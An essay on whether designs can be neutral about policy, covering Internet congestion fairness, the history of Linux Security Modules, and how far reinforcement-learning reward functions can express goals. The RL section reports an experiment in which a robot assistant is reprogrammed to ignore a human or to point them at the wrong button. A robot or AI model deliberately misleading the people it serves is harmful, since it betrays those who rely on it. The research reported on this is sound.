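Saltzer and colleagues applied the same argument to encryption, duplicate messages and recovery from crashes. In the course notes *End-to-end Arguments in System Design*, Witchel (2025) quotes their warning that the argument is "not an absolute rule" and that designers must identify the ends carefully. In the file example, the ends are two computers. The example leaves out the people who own them, which became important once those people had to share a crowded link.

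A network built this way carries packets, or small blocks of data, regardless of their contents. People can introduce a new application without the operators changing the network or even knowing that the application exists. Groups that disagree about security can use different methods side by side. This is why people saw the design as neutral between uses that nobody had invented yet. It also does very well on the test of expressiveness, since the same basic service has carried email, web pages, video and phone calls.

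The Internet has not served all applications equally well. It tries to deliver each packet but doesn't guarantee when the packet will arrive. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable for an email, but a phone call needs a short and steady delay. Floyd and Allman (2008), in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*, defend this best-effort service but accept that it can do little for applications such as phone calls when the network is congested. A programmer can write a telephone application for the Internet, but can't make it work as reliably as email on a busy link.

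### Nine connections against one

When people want to send more than a link can carry, its capacity has to be divided among them. The Internet's designers put this function at the edge of the network too. Most traffic uses TCP (Transmission Control Protocol), which runs on the computers at each end of a connection. The sending computer gradually raises its rate until packets go missing, which it treats as a sign that a link is full. It then halves the rate and starts raising it again.

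This rule pushes connections towards equal shares. Suppose two connections share a link that can carry 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), and one sends at 8 and the other at 2. The link is full, so both lose packets and halve their rates, to 4 and 1. Both then speed up by the same amount until the link is full again, at 6.5 and 3.5. After another round they are at 5.75 and 4.25. The gap halves each time, so they end up with about 5 each. Real connections don't all lose packets at the same moment, so the equality is only rough.

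Each connection gets an equal share, though, and one person can open many. If one user of the 10 Mbit/s link has one connection and another has nine, the first gets about 1 Mbit/s and the second about 9. If the first user opens eight more connections, each user gets about 5 Mbit/s. The second user can then get back to about 9 Mbit/s by increasing their total to 81 connections.

Distance also affects the shares. A connection that crosses several congested routers loses more packets than one that crosses a single congested router, so it runs more slowly. Floyd and Allman note that engineers could easily change TCP so that a packet's round-trip time had little effect on a connection's speed. However, researchers have not agreed on how round-trip time should affect speed.

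### Briscoe's alternative

Briscoe (2007), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, rejected the idea that it is fair to give every flow an equal rate. (A flow is a transfer of information between two applications, such as a TCP connection.) He compared this idea to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, however many boxes each person gets. People can gain by opening more flows than others or by keeping them open longer, and he thought file-sharing programs were thoroughly exploiting both loopholes.

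Routers can't easily close the first loophole by counting connections per user. One network address may belong to hundreds of accounts, and a sender can fake addresses. Users can also get around this by cooperating. If three pairs of computers each relay parts of the others' transfers, their three connections become nine across the bottleneck. On a 10 Mbit/s link, each of those pairs would get 3 Mbit/s, and a fourth pair that didn't join in would get 1 Mbit/s.

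Briscoe instead wanted to share out the congestion that users cause one another. On an idle link, sending more data slows nobody down, so it causes no congestion. On a congested link, he measured the congestion a user causes by multiplying the user's rate by the fraction of data that the link fails to carry, and adding this up over time. Suppose two users send at 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a link that carries only 450, for half a second. The excess is 50 out of 500, or 10%, so the first user has caused 10 kilobits of congestion and the second 15. If the second user splits the traffic into three connections of 100 kilobits per second, each causes 5 kilobits, so the total is still 15 and the user gains nothing by splitting.

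Briscoe wanted to spare customers unpredictable bills for congestion, so they could instead pay a flat monthly fee that covered a certain amount of congestion, and the provider would slow their traffic after that. Information about congestion reaches the receiving end of a path first, but the provider needs it at the sending end. He described a proposed protocol, re-ECN, that would make it available there, though in mid-2007 its specification still listed one unsolved vulnerability.

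This scheme has a policy of its own. Briscoe based it on work by Frank Kelly, who had proved that, under certain assumptions, charging for congestion gives the greatest total benefit to all users. Benefit is measured by what people will give up for extra capacity, so someone who can afford more tends to get more. Briscoe acknowledged this. He thought the Internet as a whole had to be able to use the market's notion of fairness, because the market already settled most disputes over resources between distant strangers. Groups could apply other notions locally. For example, a university might buy capacity at the market price and divide it equally among its students.

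### The replies to Briscoe

In a January 2007 mailing-list thread called *why fair sharing?*, Sergey Gorinsky wrote that fairness should be linked to the humans behind the connections, and Wroclawski (2007) recommended an early version of Briscoe's paper to him. Gorinsky thought linking fairness to humans would require "a very different network architecture". Antonov (2007) largely agreed with Briscoe but thought it was a mistake to look at costs and ignore benefits, because Internet providers maximise profit and so have an interest in favouring their most profitable customers. His objection concerns what providers would do, and doesn't make equal rates for connections any fairer.

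Floyd and Allman wrote their defence after reading Briscoe, though they said it was not meant as a rebuttal. They argued that roughly equal rates for connections required no special equipment in routers and no complicated contracts between providers, had worked for about 20 years, and gave everyone a reasonable chance of some capacity. They didn't argue that equal rates were the best or only reasonable goal. They also denied that "you get what you pay for" was the agreed goal of the Internet, and pointed to the many people in the network neutrality debate who would reject it.

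Floyd and Allman conceded that users could game the system and that nobody had settled what should count as one flow. They also reported that software companies had set their own limits, with Windows XP Home allowing five simultaneous peer-to-peer connections and Windows XP Pro allowing ten. If a Home user and a Pro user used all their connections over the same 10 Mbit/s bottleneck, the Pro user would get about 6.7 Mbit/s and the Home user about 3.3. Microsoft probably did not intend the choice of Windows edition to determine how neighbours shared a link.

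Hydra's designers had a similar fairness problem in their kernel, but it is harder to fix on the Internet because no single group controls all the computers that follow the rule.

Floyd and Allman's strongest argument is practical. Briscoe showed that sharing capacity equally between connections is a poor way to share it equally between people, but his alternative needed a new protocol and new arrangements between companies, and the existing method needed neither. However, a rule that is easy to run can still favour the people who open the most connections.

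### Current guidance on new methods

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards, has since moved away from treating equal shares as the main test. *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst, eds., 2025), which replaced a 2007 document by Floyd and Allman, asks developers to examine how connections using a new method share capacity. It notes, however, that the comparison may not be useful if the connections need different rates or finish quickly.

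When a new method competes with existing ones, Duke and Fairhurst ask whether it does more harm than the methods the IETF has already standardised. Harm includes longer delays, more lost packets and unequal capacity. Developers must also check whether the new method could starve other traffic. The guidance mostly sets no thresholds, so the IETF community has to weigh the results case by case.

This test is more sensible than strict equality, but it takes existing traffic as the baseline. Suppose the user with one connection switched to a method as aggressive as nine ordinary connections. The two users would then get 5 Mbit/s each, and each of the second user's nine connections would fall from 1 Mbit/s to about 0.56. The new method would have harmed ordinary traffic when counted by connection, even though it made the link fairer when counted by person.

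The IETF also can't stop anyone from using a method it hasn't approved. CUBIC became the default in Linux and carried a significant fraction of TCP connections before anyone submitted a description of it to the IETF in 2015. Google developed another method, BBR, and used it widely for its own services. The first version caused sustained packet loss when several BBR connections shared a link whose router had too little memory for waiting packets. Google fixed this in later versions. The end-to-end design lets anyone change how their own computer sends data, but a company with billions of connections can also affect how other people's data travels.

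### Designing for continuing disagreement

Briscoe wanted the network to allow for different notions of fairness as they came and went, and took the phrase "design for tussle" from earlier work by four of the Internet's architects. In *Tussle in cyberspace*, Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues (2005) use "tussle" for the continuing struggle between parties with conflicting interests, such as people who want to talk in private and governments that want to listen. They first presented the argument at a conference in 2002.

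"Tussle in Cyberspace" argues that designers can't be neutral in conflicts over the Internet. A protocol makes some results easy and others hard, so whoever writes it helps one side or another. Designers also can't settle these conflicts for good, because a party that loses under a rigid design will look for ways to break it or work around it. The paper advises designers to let the results differ from place to place and change over time.

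Designers can keep disputes from spreading by separating the functions people fight over from those they don't. Internet domain names both identified machines and expressed trademarks, so legal disputes over brands also affected the system for finding machines. Clark and colleagues thought designers could have predicted this and used the names that express trademarks for as little else as possible.

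Briscoe describes another example, from file sharing. Providers wanted to limit customers who used a lot of capacity, but they couldn't tell from the network who was causing congestion. Some instead inspected packet contents and slowed down particular applications. This turned a dispute about how much capacity customers could use into one about which programs they could run. The equipment providers installed could also interfere with applications not yet invented, which partly defeated the purpose of the end-to-end design.

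The other advice is to leave choices open to the people affected. Email lets users pick their mail server, so they can leave an unreliable one or find one that filters spam better. But an open choice is worth most to people with the knowledge and money to use it. The rest get whatever their provider or an application's developers picked for them.

### What a policy language leaves out

An obvious way to leave a choice open is to give people a language for stating their policies. A company might write rules for its firewall, the equipment that decides which packets may enter its network, and change them whenever it likes without changing the firewall itself. This seems to separate policy cleanly from mechanism.

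Clark and colleagues point out that such languages work "by imposing an ontology on what can be expressed". An ontology here is the set of things the language has terms for, such as addresses, applications and times of day. The language's designer picks that set, usually before most of the disputes arise. If the language has terms only for a packet's source, destination and application, the company can block all video calls or all traffic from a rival. But it can't write a rule that admits a video call only if the recipient has agreed to it, because the language has no term for consent. The hotel's card lock had the same limitation with the rule about the cash room.

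The limit is easy to miss because a language can treat all the policies that people can write in it equally. Policies that can't be written in it never appear, so nobody sees them being refused. A person who wants one may end up with the nearest rule the language allows, such as a ban on all video calls, which suits people who wanted that ban anyway.

Policies also depend on the information that a mechanism supplies, so a more powerful language can't make every policy possible. Suppose engineers let operators load any program into a router, including one to divide a link equally between people. The program would need information about which packets came from which person, and as Briscoe argued, packets don't carry that information reliably. The operator would have to divide the link between addresses or connections instead.

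Engineers could try to supply more information, as Re-ECN attempted to do for congestion, but the decision to add it can itself be contested. If every packet identified the person who sent it, operators could share links equally between people, but governments could also find out much more easily who had written what. Without those labels, operators cannot even state a policy of equal shares per person. It is hard to see how a designer could be neutral when choosing whether to include them.

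Clark and colleagues conclude that there is "no pure separation of policy from mechanism". Policy languages are still useful. A company that can rewrite its firewall rules is much better off than one that has to replace the firewall, and a small vocabulary makes rules easier to check. But before calling a language neutral, we would have to know which policies people are likely to want and whether its vocabulary can express them.

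### Engineers who called their network neutral

Shilton's *Engaging Values Despite Neutrality* is a study of a team that was trying to replace the Internet's basic protocols. In the team's design, Named Data Networking (NDN), a computer asks for data by name, and any machine with a copy can supply it. The project involved ten campuses and received more than $13.5 million from the US National Science Foundation, which also paid for Shilton to join the team and raise questions about values. Her material from 2011 to 2014 included about 50 hours of field notes and recordings, and interviews with 13 team members.

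These conversations were hard to keep going. When Shilton or outside experts raised a problem such as government wiretapping, team members often replied that it was a matter for lawyers or application developers. One project leader wanted to say "loud and clear" in a paper that NDN could do great good but that bad people could abuse it. She also wanted to cite Richard Feynman's remark that scientific knowledge comes without instructions on how to use it. Yet the same people argued heatedly about how well NDN would resist government surveillance.

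According to Shilton, the engineers largely used "neutral" to mean interoperable, or able to work with any system built on top. They wanted NDN to become the new "narrow waist" of the Internet, the small set of rules that all communication has to follow and that should require as little as possible. They thought building in other values, such as security, might spoil that simplicity. So when they claimed neutrality, they were partly expressing a value they held strongly, that nobody's application should be shut out.

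The engineers were describing expressiveness, in the sense used for the other systems. One of them also said, reasonably, that privacy depends more on regulation and on how people implement a system than on its architecture. Architecture alone certainly doesn't determine privacy, but it can make privacy easier or harder to provide, and Shilton notes that NDN, like any architecture, would support some kinds of communication more efficiently than others.

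Some of these differences came from the team's design choices. Because data could come from any machine, readers needed a way to check that a news article really came from *The New York Times*, so the team built in digital signatures that show who produced a piece of data. Signatures take up bandwidth and storage, and one project leader said they also raised privacy concerns. They are very useful to a newspaper that wants readers to trust its articles, but someone who wanted to publish anonymously would probably have to do extra work to keep the signature from identifying them.

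People noticed other consequences only when they used the system. A staff member who had set up an office webcam to test NDN's video program realised that it was filming high-school interns, and that machines across the network might copy the pictures. He wondered whether to put up a sign warning people that they gave up the rights to their image by entering the room. Most of the team didn't use an NDN application until several years into the project, because the basic protocols had to come first.

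Shilton studied only one project, and she was there to encourage discussion of values, so her findings can't show how common these attitudes are among engineers. But the findings do suggest why sincere engineers might call a system neutral while disagreeing about what to build into it. The engineers she studied were thinking of the applications the system would accept, and only a camera in an office made one of them notice the people in front of it.

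## Linux Security Modules: a framework meant to take any security policy

An interface between programs, like a policy language, can leave out something that a policy needs. Linux's security interface was supposed to suit every policy but had such a gap, and the people who needed the missing piece spent more than two years getting it added.

In 2001 the US National Security Agency presented Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) at a meeting of kernel developers. Ordinary Linux lets a file's owner decide who may read it, and lets the administrator's account, called root, do almost anything. SELinux adds rules that bind even programs running as root. It labels every file and process, and its rules define what processes with one label may do to files with another. The rules might let a web server read web pages but not the password file, even after an attacker has taken over the server.

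Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over the kernel, wanted better support for security but didn't want to pick a winner. He complained in emails that spring that there were as many opinions about the right kind of security as there were people. According to Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Modules*, he asked for something "truly generic", so that changing the security model would only mean loading a different module into the kernel. It also had to be simple and efficient, disturb the kernel as little as possible, and support the kernel's existing scheme for dividing up root's powers. (Linux calls these powers capabilities, but they have little to do with Hydra's.)

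The result was the Linux Security Modules framework, or LSM. Crispin Cowan, whose company WireX sold a hardened version of Linux, started the project, and developers from several rival security projects joined.

### How a hook works

When a program requests a new directory, the kernel finds the parent directory, checks for errors such as a name already in use, and applies the ordinary permissions. If the request passes, the kernel calls a function in the security module. This call, known as a hook, passes the module the parent directory, the new name and the new directory's permissions. If the module returns an error, the kernel refuses the request. Otherwise it creates the directory and calls a second hook, which lets the module label the new directory.

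The kernel also attaches an empty field to each process, file, network packet and similar object. A module can store a label or any other data there, and the kernel never interprets it. If nobody has loaded a module, built-in functions apply the traditional rule that root can do anything. So the framework has a default policy, though it is the one Linux already used.

These hooks added much less overhead than Hydra's Policy Modules because the modules run inside the kernel. In tests by Wright and colleagues, compiling the kernel took at most 0.3% longer. A web server accepted about 5 to 7% fewer connections per second, mostly because of hooks in the network filter. Without those hooks, it accepted only 1 to 2% fewer. With SELinux loaded, it accepted about 16% fewer on one processor and 21% fewer on two, but much of that drop came from SELinux's own policy.

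### Modules that can only refuse

The kernel usually calls a module only when it is about to allow a request, so the module can refuse that request but usually can't allow one that the kernel would refuse.

For example, suppose only Alice can read a file, and her company wants a policy that lets her deputy, Bob, read it while she is on leave. When Bob tries to open the file, the ordinary permissions stop him before the kernel reaches the hook. The company could make the file readable by everyone and have the module refuse everyone except Alice and Bob, but then anyone could read it if the module failed to load.

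The one exception is the check for whether a process holds one of root's powers. The kernel makes this check in more than 500 places, and a module can grant the power even after the ordinary permissions have denied access. But as Wright and colleagues explain in a companion paper, *Linux Security Module Framework*, the check gives the module very little context. If Bob's program needs the power to override file permissions, the module receives a request for that power but no information about which file the program is trying to access.

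The designers limited the hooks in this way because the kernel mixed permission checks with error checks and stopped at the first failure. Consulting a module about every refusal would have required many more hooks, but Torvalds had demanded a small change.

Engineers at the computer maker SGI wrote a patch for "authoritative" hooks, which would have let a module grant access the kernel had denied, as well as deny access it had allowed. Cowan (2001), in *Authoritative Hooks*, turned the patch down. He thought it was more invasive, made it easier for a module to undermine the basic permissions by accident, and was more likely to introduce kernel bugs. He also feared that kernel developers would reject the whole framework. Schaufler (2001), replying for SGI, called these concerns insignificant compared with the limits of hooks that can only deny access. He accused the group of deciding to "compromise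 the product in order to make the sale".

SGI wanted to use the framework for access control lists, which can give named individuals access to a file, and for auditing, which records what people try to do. A developer pointed out in a 2006 mailing-list discussion that even authoritative hooks would not have been enough for auditing, because the kernel never checks permission to open a file that doesn't exist. Kernel developers eventually gave auditing its own calls, outside LSM.

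### Half of a file's name

WireX had its own security system, SubDomain, which later became AppArmor. Its rules refer to files by path, and an administrator can write them without labelling any files. For instance, the rule "/srv/htdocs/** r" lets a program read everything in that folder.

Linux builds a file's path from two pieces. Suppose a disk contains the file "reports/may.txt", and the administrator mounts the disk (attaches it to the directory tree) at "/srv". The file's path is then "/srv/reports/may.txt". One kernel structure records the file's position on the disk, and another records where the disk is mounted. The hooks for operations such as creating and deleting files received the first structure but not the second. If the same disk was also mounted at "/backup", AppArmor couldn't determine which of the two paths a program had used.

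SELinux didn't need the mount information, because its labels belong to the file itself. Wright and colleagues had put the security fields on files rather than on names because one file can have several names, some objects such as pipes are not files at all, and the structures that hold mount information were often unavailable at that point in the code. In the companion paper, they wrote that the hooks sat where "the full context of an access request can be seen", which was true for a policy based on labels but not for one based on paths.

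Favouritism is not a good explanation for the gap. SELinux heavily influenced the framework, but Smalley (2006), an SELinux developer at the National Security Agency, pointed out that the people at WireX who worked on AppArmor had proposed the original file hooks. Their proposal left out information that their own product needed.

### Whether paths are a sound basis for security

When AppArmor's developers submitted their code for inclusion in Linux in April 2006, Smalley separated the question of whether the kernel should base security on paths at all from the question of whether LSM suited a system that did. He thought LSM did not suit such a system, and he advised adding new hooks "at the proper location where the information is available".

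Smalley also objected to identifying files by their paths. A rule may protect a file under one name while a program reaches it under another, which he said gives the administrator "a false sense of security". AppArmor's developers had argued that the worst security is the kind nobody uses because it is too hard, but Smalley thought the worst kind was security that doesn't do what it claims.

The *AppArmor FAQ* (2007), which the developers posted, argues for using paths because programs rely on them. The login program opens "/etc/passwd" and trusts whatever it finds there. If a tool replaces that file with a new copy, a rule about the path covers the copy automatically, whereas SELinux needs the copy to have the right label. The FAQ accepts that labels are a good way to keep secrets, because a label stays with the data as it moves, but presents paths as the easier way to make sure that programs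 get the right files.

Cowan added another argument in the comments on *Kernel Summit 2006* (2006), a report by the Linux news site LWN. AppArmor lists the files that a program may use, so giving a forbidden file a second name doesn't help an attacker unless the list covers that name too. But if a program may read everything in "/tmp", someone could expose the password file by creating a link to it there. AppArmor tries to control who can create such links, but it leaves most programs on a machine unconfined, and Smalley's objection that an attacker could work through those is harder to answer. AppArmor may still be the better choice for an administrator who mainly wants to limit the damage from a compromised web server, because it is much easier to set up.

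Some developers suggested translating AppArmor's rules into SELinux's. A project called SEEdit did this, but according to the FAQ, any change to the policy then required relabelling the whole file system, and the rules couldn't cover files that didn't exist yet. SELinux could therefore express much of what AppArmor's users wanted, but they had to do a lot more work.

Torvalds and others at the 2006 summit thought that AppArmor's use of paths was no reason to keep it out of the kernel. Some developers wanted to remove LSM, since SELinux was still the only module in the kernel and Smalley said it could manage without the framework. Torvalds kept LSM because he saw no prospect of agreement on a single policy. By April 2008, he had ruled that path-based modules were entirely acceptable (Corbet 2008, *TOMOYO Linux and pathname-based security*). Sceptics could no longer block a module for using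 paths, but its developers still had to find a way to get the mount information.

### The attempts to supply the mount information

By then a second team had the same problem. Its project, TOMOYO Linux, also uses paths and began in 2003 as a research project at the Japanese company NTT DATA (Harada 2008, *Realities of Mainlining*). Takeda (2008), one of TOMOYO's developers, proposed another patch in a message that listed what the two teams had tried and why each approach had failed. Al Viro, who appears in the list, maintained the part of the kernel that handles files.

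| Approach | Objection |
|---|---|
| Search the process's list of mounts for the one that matches | Ambiguous if a disk is mounted in two places, and could make the kernel freeze |
| Pass the mount information down through the kernel's file functions | Viro wanted the code for individual file systems to know nothing about mounts |
| Move the existing hooks to where the mount information was available | Smalley objected that the modules' checks would then come before the ordinary permissions |
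| Store the mount information in the kernel's record of each process | Reviewers considered this an abuse of that record |
| Add separate hooks for TOMOYO, outside LSM | If every module did this, there would be no point in having LSM |
| Store only the path of the mount in the process's record | Nobody explicitly rejected this, but it seemed to be slow |

AppArmor's 2006 version used the search, which its developers called a temporary workaround. According to the FAQ, the search could find the wrong mount. It could also freeze the kernel because it needed a lock on the list of mounts. One process could hold that lock while waiting for a second lock, and another process could hold the second lock while waiting for the first, so neither could continue.

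In June 2007 Johansen (2007) posted a series of 44 patches from AppArmor's developers, several of which passed the mount information from function to function until it reached the hooks. Christoph Hellwig, a file system developer, replied that reviewers had already rejected such additions in another discussion. Andreas Gruenbacher, who had worked on the patches, answered that security modules were free to ignore the extra information. That was true, but it didn't address the concern that all the functions in between would have to carry it.

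Most of these objections were reasonable, and a reviewer could raise them without disliking path-based policies. Viro wanted to keep file systems simple, Smalley wanted to preserve the order of SELinux's checks, and others wanted to keep a single set of hooks. But together the objections kept out path-based policies, even after Torvalds had ruled that they were welcome.

In September 2008 Serge Hallyn, another kernel developer, said he thought Viro and others had already made it clear that the answer was to add new hooks. Handa (2008), TOMOYO's main architect, thanked him for the hint and asked Viro whether new hooks would be acceptable. Smalley had recommended the same solution in April 2006.

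Takeda's patch added eight hooks, for creating, deleting, linking, renaming and shortening files and directories. The kernel calls them slightly earlier than the old ones, while it still has the mount information. The September version added 317 lines and didn't change the old hooks. James Morris, who maintained the kernel's security code, asked for the new hooks to be optional, so that people who didn't use paths could leave them out. Viro accepted Takeda's final version on 31 December 2008.

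Morris (2009) counted 15 rounds of postings before TOMOYO became part of Linux 2.6.30 in June 2009. AppArmor followed in 2.6.36 the next year.

The repair did not treat paths and labels quite equally. When a program tries to create a directory, the kernel now calls a path-based module such as TOMOYO before it checks the ordinary permissions, and calls SELinux afterwards. A path-based module may therefore have to handle requests that would have failed anyway, which can clutter its logs. Smalley had refused to accept having the existing hooks called before the ordinary permission checks.

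### Running several modules together

In the original framework, the kernel recognised only one module at a time. Other modules could be added only if the first allowed it, and the first then controlled when they were called and how their results were combined. All the modules shared the single empty field on each object, so two modules that both stored labels there could overwrite each other's labels.

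Wright and colleagues left the problem of running several modules together to module developers, since security policies can contradict one another and there is no general way to combine them. Torvalds had advised against trying. But people often want more than one kind of protection, and Casey Schaufler, who had argued for authoritative hooks at SGI, became one of the main developers of this "stacking" of modules. The kernel now keeps an ordered list of modules and gives each its own storage. A request fails if any module denies it.

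This rule for combining answers is simple because modules can only refuse. Schaufler (2022), in *Authoritative hooks*, wrote that stacking would have been impossible if his side had won in 2001. If one module answered yes and another no, and each had the final say, the kernel would have no way to decide. "Impossible" is a bit strong, since the designers could have ranked the modules or let them vote, but as he also pointed out, any such rule would have taken the final say away from at least one module. Allowing modules only to refuse had frustrated SGI, but it made it much easier to lift the limit on combining them.

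Stacking was limited because some parts of the kernel, including the audit records and the options for mounting a disk, had room for only one module's labels. In June 2025 Schaufler proposed changes to these parts in *No exclusive LSMs*, and reported testing the changes with SELinux, Smack and AppArmor. He wrote Smack, a label-based module that in 2008 became the second module to join the kernel.

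Administrators choose the modules and most of their order in the kernel's configuration or with a start-up setting, as Wallace (2026) describes in a correction to the outdated manual. This is less flexible than what Torvalds originally requested, because since 2008 developers have had to build security modules into the kernel, so an administrator can't load a new one into a running machine.

BPF, the restricted form of program that Linux also accepts for scheduling, has restored some of that flexibility. Since 2020 administrators have been able to attach BPF programs to the security hooks and replace those programs while the machine is running. A company could write almost any rule this way, provided that the rule uses only information available to the program at the hook and only refuses requests, so it still couldn't use BPF to let Bob read Alice's file.

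Landlock, which joined the kernel in 2021, lets an ordinary program restrict itself without an administrator's help. A document viewer, for example, could give up access to everything except the document it is showing. Landlock uses several of the path hooks added in 2008 for AppArmor and TOMOYO, although its own rules refer to files and folders themselves rather than to the text of their paths. SELinux, Smack, AppArmor and Landlock were all still under active development in 2026, which is good evidence that the framework can support several quite different models.

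### Why developers could repair one gap and not another

The missing mount information was fairly easy to supply, at least technically, because the kernel already had it a few steps earlier. Internet operators who want to share a link equally between people have no such source for the information they need.

Anyone could also read the kernel's code, find where the information disappeared, and publish a change, and nobody had to wait for permission to use it. SUSE, a Linux distributor, shipped AppArmor years before the official kernel included it, and the TOMOYO team maintained a separate version with its own hooks. Tony Jones, who presented AppArmor at the 2006 summit, could therefore argue that people used and liked it.

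Even so, the work took years, and companies paid for much of it. NTT DATA supported TOMOYO, while Novell and later Canonical supported AppArmor. A small group with an unusual policy and no sponsor might well have given up after the third or fourth rejection.

The kernel developers' attitude to new hooks also favoured people who had already built something. Smalley said that proposals for hooks were fine as long as someone would also submit a module that used them, and he liked the idea of removing unused hooks. This keeps the interface small and easier to check, but the framework then makes no provision for a policy that nobody has written yet.

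Authoritative hooks were not accepted, even though the code was open and SGI had noticed the problem in 2001, before LSM was part of Linux, and had a patch ready. Cowan told SGI that there would be plenty of room to expand the framework later. Schaufler replied that backward compatibility would probably prevent it, and he was largely right. The path hooks were a small addition that existing modules could ignore, whereas authoritative hooks would have changed what a refusal meant for every module. By the time the framework was well established, its users depended on stacking, which required modules that could only refuse.

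## Reinforcement learning: what a reward function can and cannot express

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, and the designer has to state every goal as a reward function. This limits how goals can be specified, much as Linux's security hooks limit a module by giving it certain information and accepting only certain answers. The learning algorithm can stay the same whether the rewards come from a chess score or a clean floor, so mechanism and policy look very well separated.

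### How a reward function states a goal

A robot vacuum cleaner's state might consist of its position, its battery level and which tiles are dirty. Its actions are to move one tile, suck or recharge. After each action the state changes, sometimes partly by chance. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function gives a number for each combination of state and action, such as 1 for cleaning a dirty tile and −20 for running the battery flat.

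Training aims for the policy with the highest average return, which is the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the robot receives rewards of 1, 0 and 5 in that order, its return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5, or 5.05.

A standard reward function is also Markov, meaning that it depends only on the present state and action. This makes learning much easier, because an algorithm can work out how good a state is from the states that can follow it, without tracking every route the agent might have taken to reach it. The Markov property also restricts the goals a designer can state.

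### One design for many tasks

Some of the best evidence for neutrality comes from the algorithm DreamerV3. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested it on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including robot walking, Atari games and Minecraft, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025). Using the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 did better than specialised algorithms that experts had tuned for particular domains. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, a task that takes a long series of steps with few rewards along the way.

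DreamerV3 has a world model that predicts the results of actions, a critic that estimates the reward to come, and an actor that chooses actions. Much of the engineering went into making these parts work with rewards of any size. One game may give thousands of points and another a single point at the end, and an algorithm tuned for one can explore far too little or too much in the other. DreamerV3 scales large returns down to a standard range but leaves small ones alone to avoid amplifying noise. The design does well on the cost test because people removed a bias that earlier algorithms had.

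But the researchers trained a new agent for each task, and left sharing one world model across domains to future work. Each world model also learns to predict its task's reward, so it is partly fitted to one goal. The results are evidence that the same design can be trained for many goals, but they provide little evidence about whether a trained agent can switch between them. Every task also came with a reward that somebody had already written, so the results can't show whether a reward can be written for every goal.

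In a smaller experiment, the researchers changed the goal and left the rest of the agent in place. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, put two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, in an arena with two buttons, one of which was correct. One robot played a human who didn't know which button to press, and the other played an assistant who did. About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where both robots would end up, scored each result and chose the action with the best score. (The assistant did not learn anything, so this was not reinforcement learning, but the score did the job of a reward.)

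When the score counted only the human's result, the assistant pointed out the correct button whenever the human headed for the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code so that the score counted only the assistant's own result. The assistant went straight to the correct button and ignored the human. When they set the score to the negative of the human's result, the assistant waited until the human approached the correct button and then pointed at the wrong one. They concluded that building an ethical robot also makes it easy to build an unethical one, and that preventing this is a matter for the law.

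The robot does very well on replaceability, because replacing its goal takes a one-line change. It does worse on expressiveness, because its score used only the final positions. Suppose a designer wanted an assistant that never points at the wrong button. A human who ends up at the wrong button is in the same position whether the assistant misled them or they went unprompted, so no score based on final positions could express the rule.

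### Keeping to the same side of the road

A Markov reward can depend on actions as well as positions, so it could penalise the pointing. But *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) identifies some very simple goals that no Markov reward can express.

Imagine a car that drives back and forth between two streets. Its designer doesn't mind whether it keeps left or right, as long as it keeps to the same side on both. (In the original example the agent has to take a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns it into this one.) Let a be the rewards on the first street and b those on the second. Leaving out the discount, a round trip earns:

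| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Yes | a(left) + b(left) |
| Right, right | Yes | a(right) + b(right) |
| Left, right | No | a(left) + b(right) |
| Right, left | No | a(right) + b(left) |

The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones. If left-left and right-right are both optimal and earn 10 each, the two mixed policies must earn 20 between them. Neither can earn more than 10, so both earn 10 and are optimal too. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies both of the second street's rewards by the same factor. The designer would need the reward on the second street to depend on what the car did on the first, which a Markov reward can't do.

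Goals without a suitable reward function are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists. This is useful to a designer who knows exactly where the agent will work. But the paper also proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward working in both. A laboratory that builds an agent first and chooses its goal later would have to recheck the reward whenever the agent moved to a new environment.

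### The conditions for the reward hypothesis

Much of the field has worked on the assumption that such cases don't matter. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They start from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

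- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if an apple is better than a banana, then a coin toss between an apple and chocolate is better than the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
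- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a discount for that step, which lies between 0 and 1.

The first four are the classic conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and guarantee that a single number can score each whole history. With only those four, the reward for a step might depend on everything that came before it. The fifth lets the score break up into separate steps:

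u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest)

The car's goal violates the fifth condition. A future in which the car keeps left is better than one in which it keeps right if the car kept left on the first street, but worse if it kept right there. A discount can shrink or remove the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse which one is better.

So whether the hypothesis holds depends on the goals in question, and each condition rules out some goals that people seem to have. For example, someone may think that justice and mercy can't be ranked against each other, which is different from thinking them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to give up such goals, because a reward puts everything on one scale.

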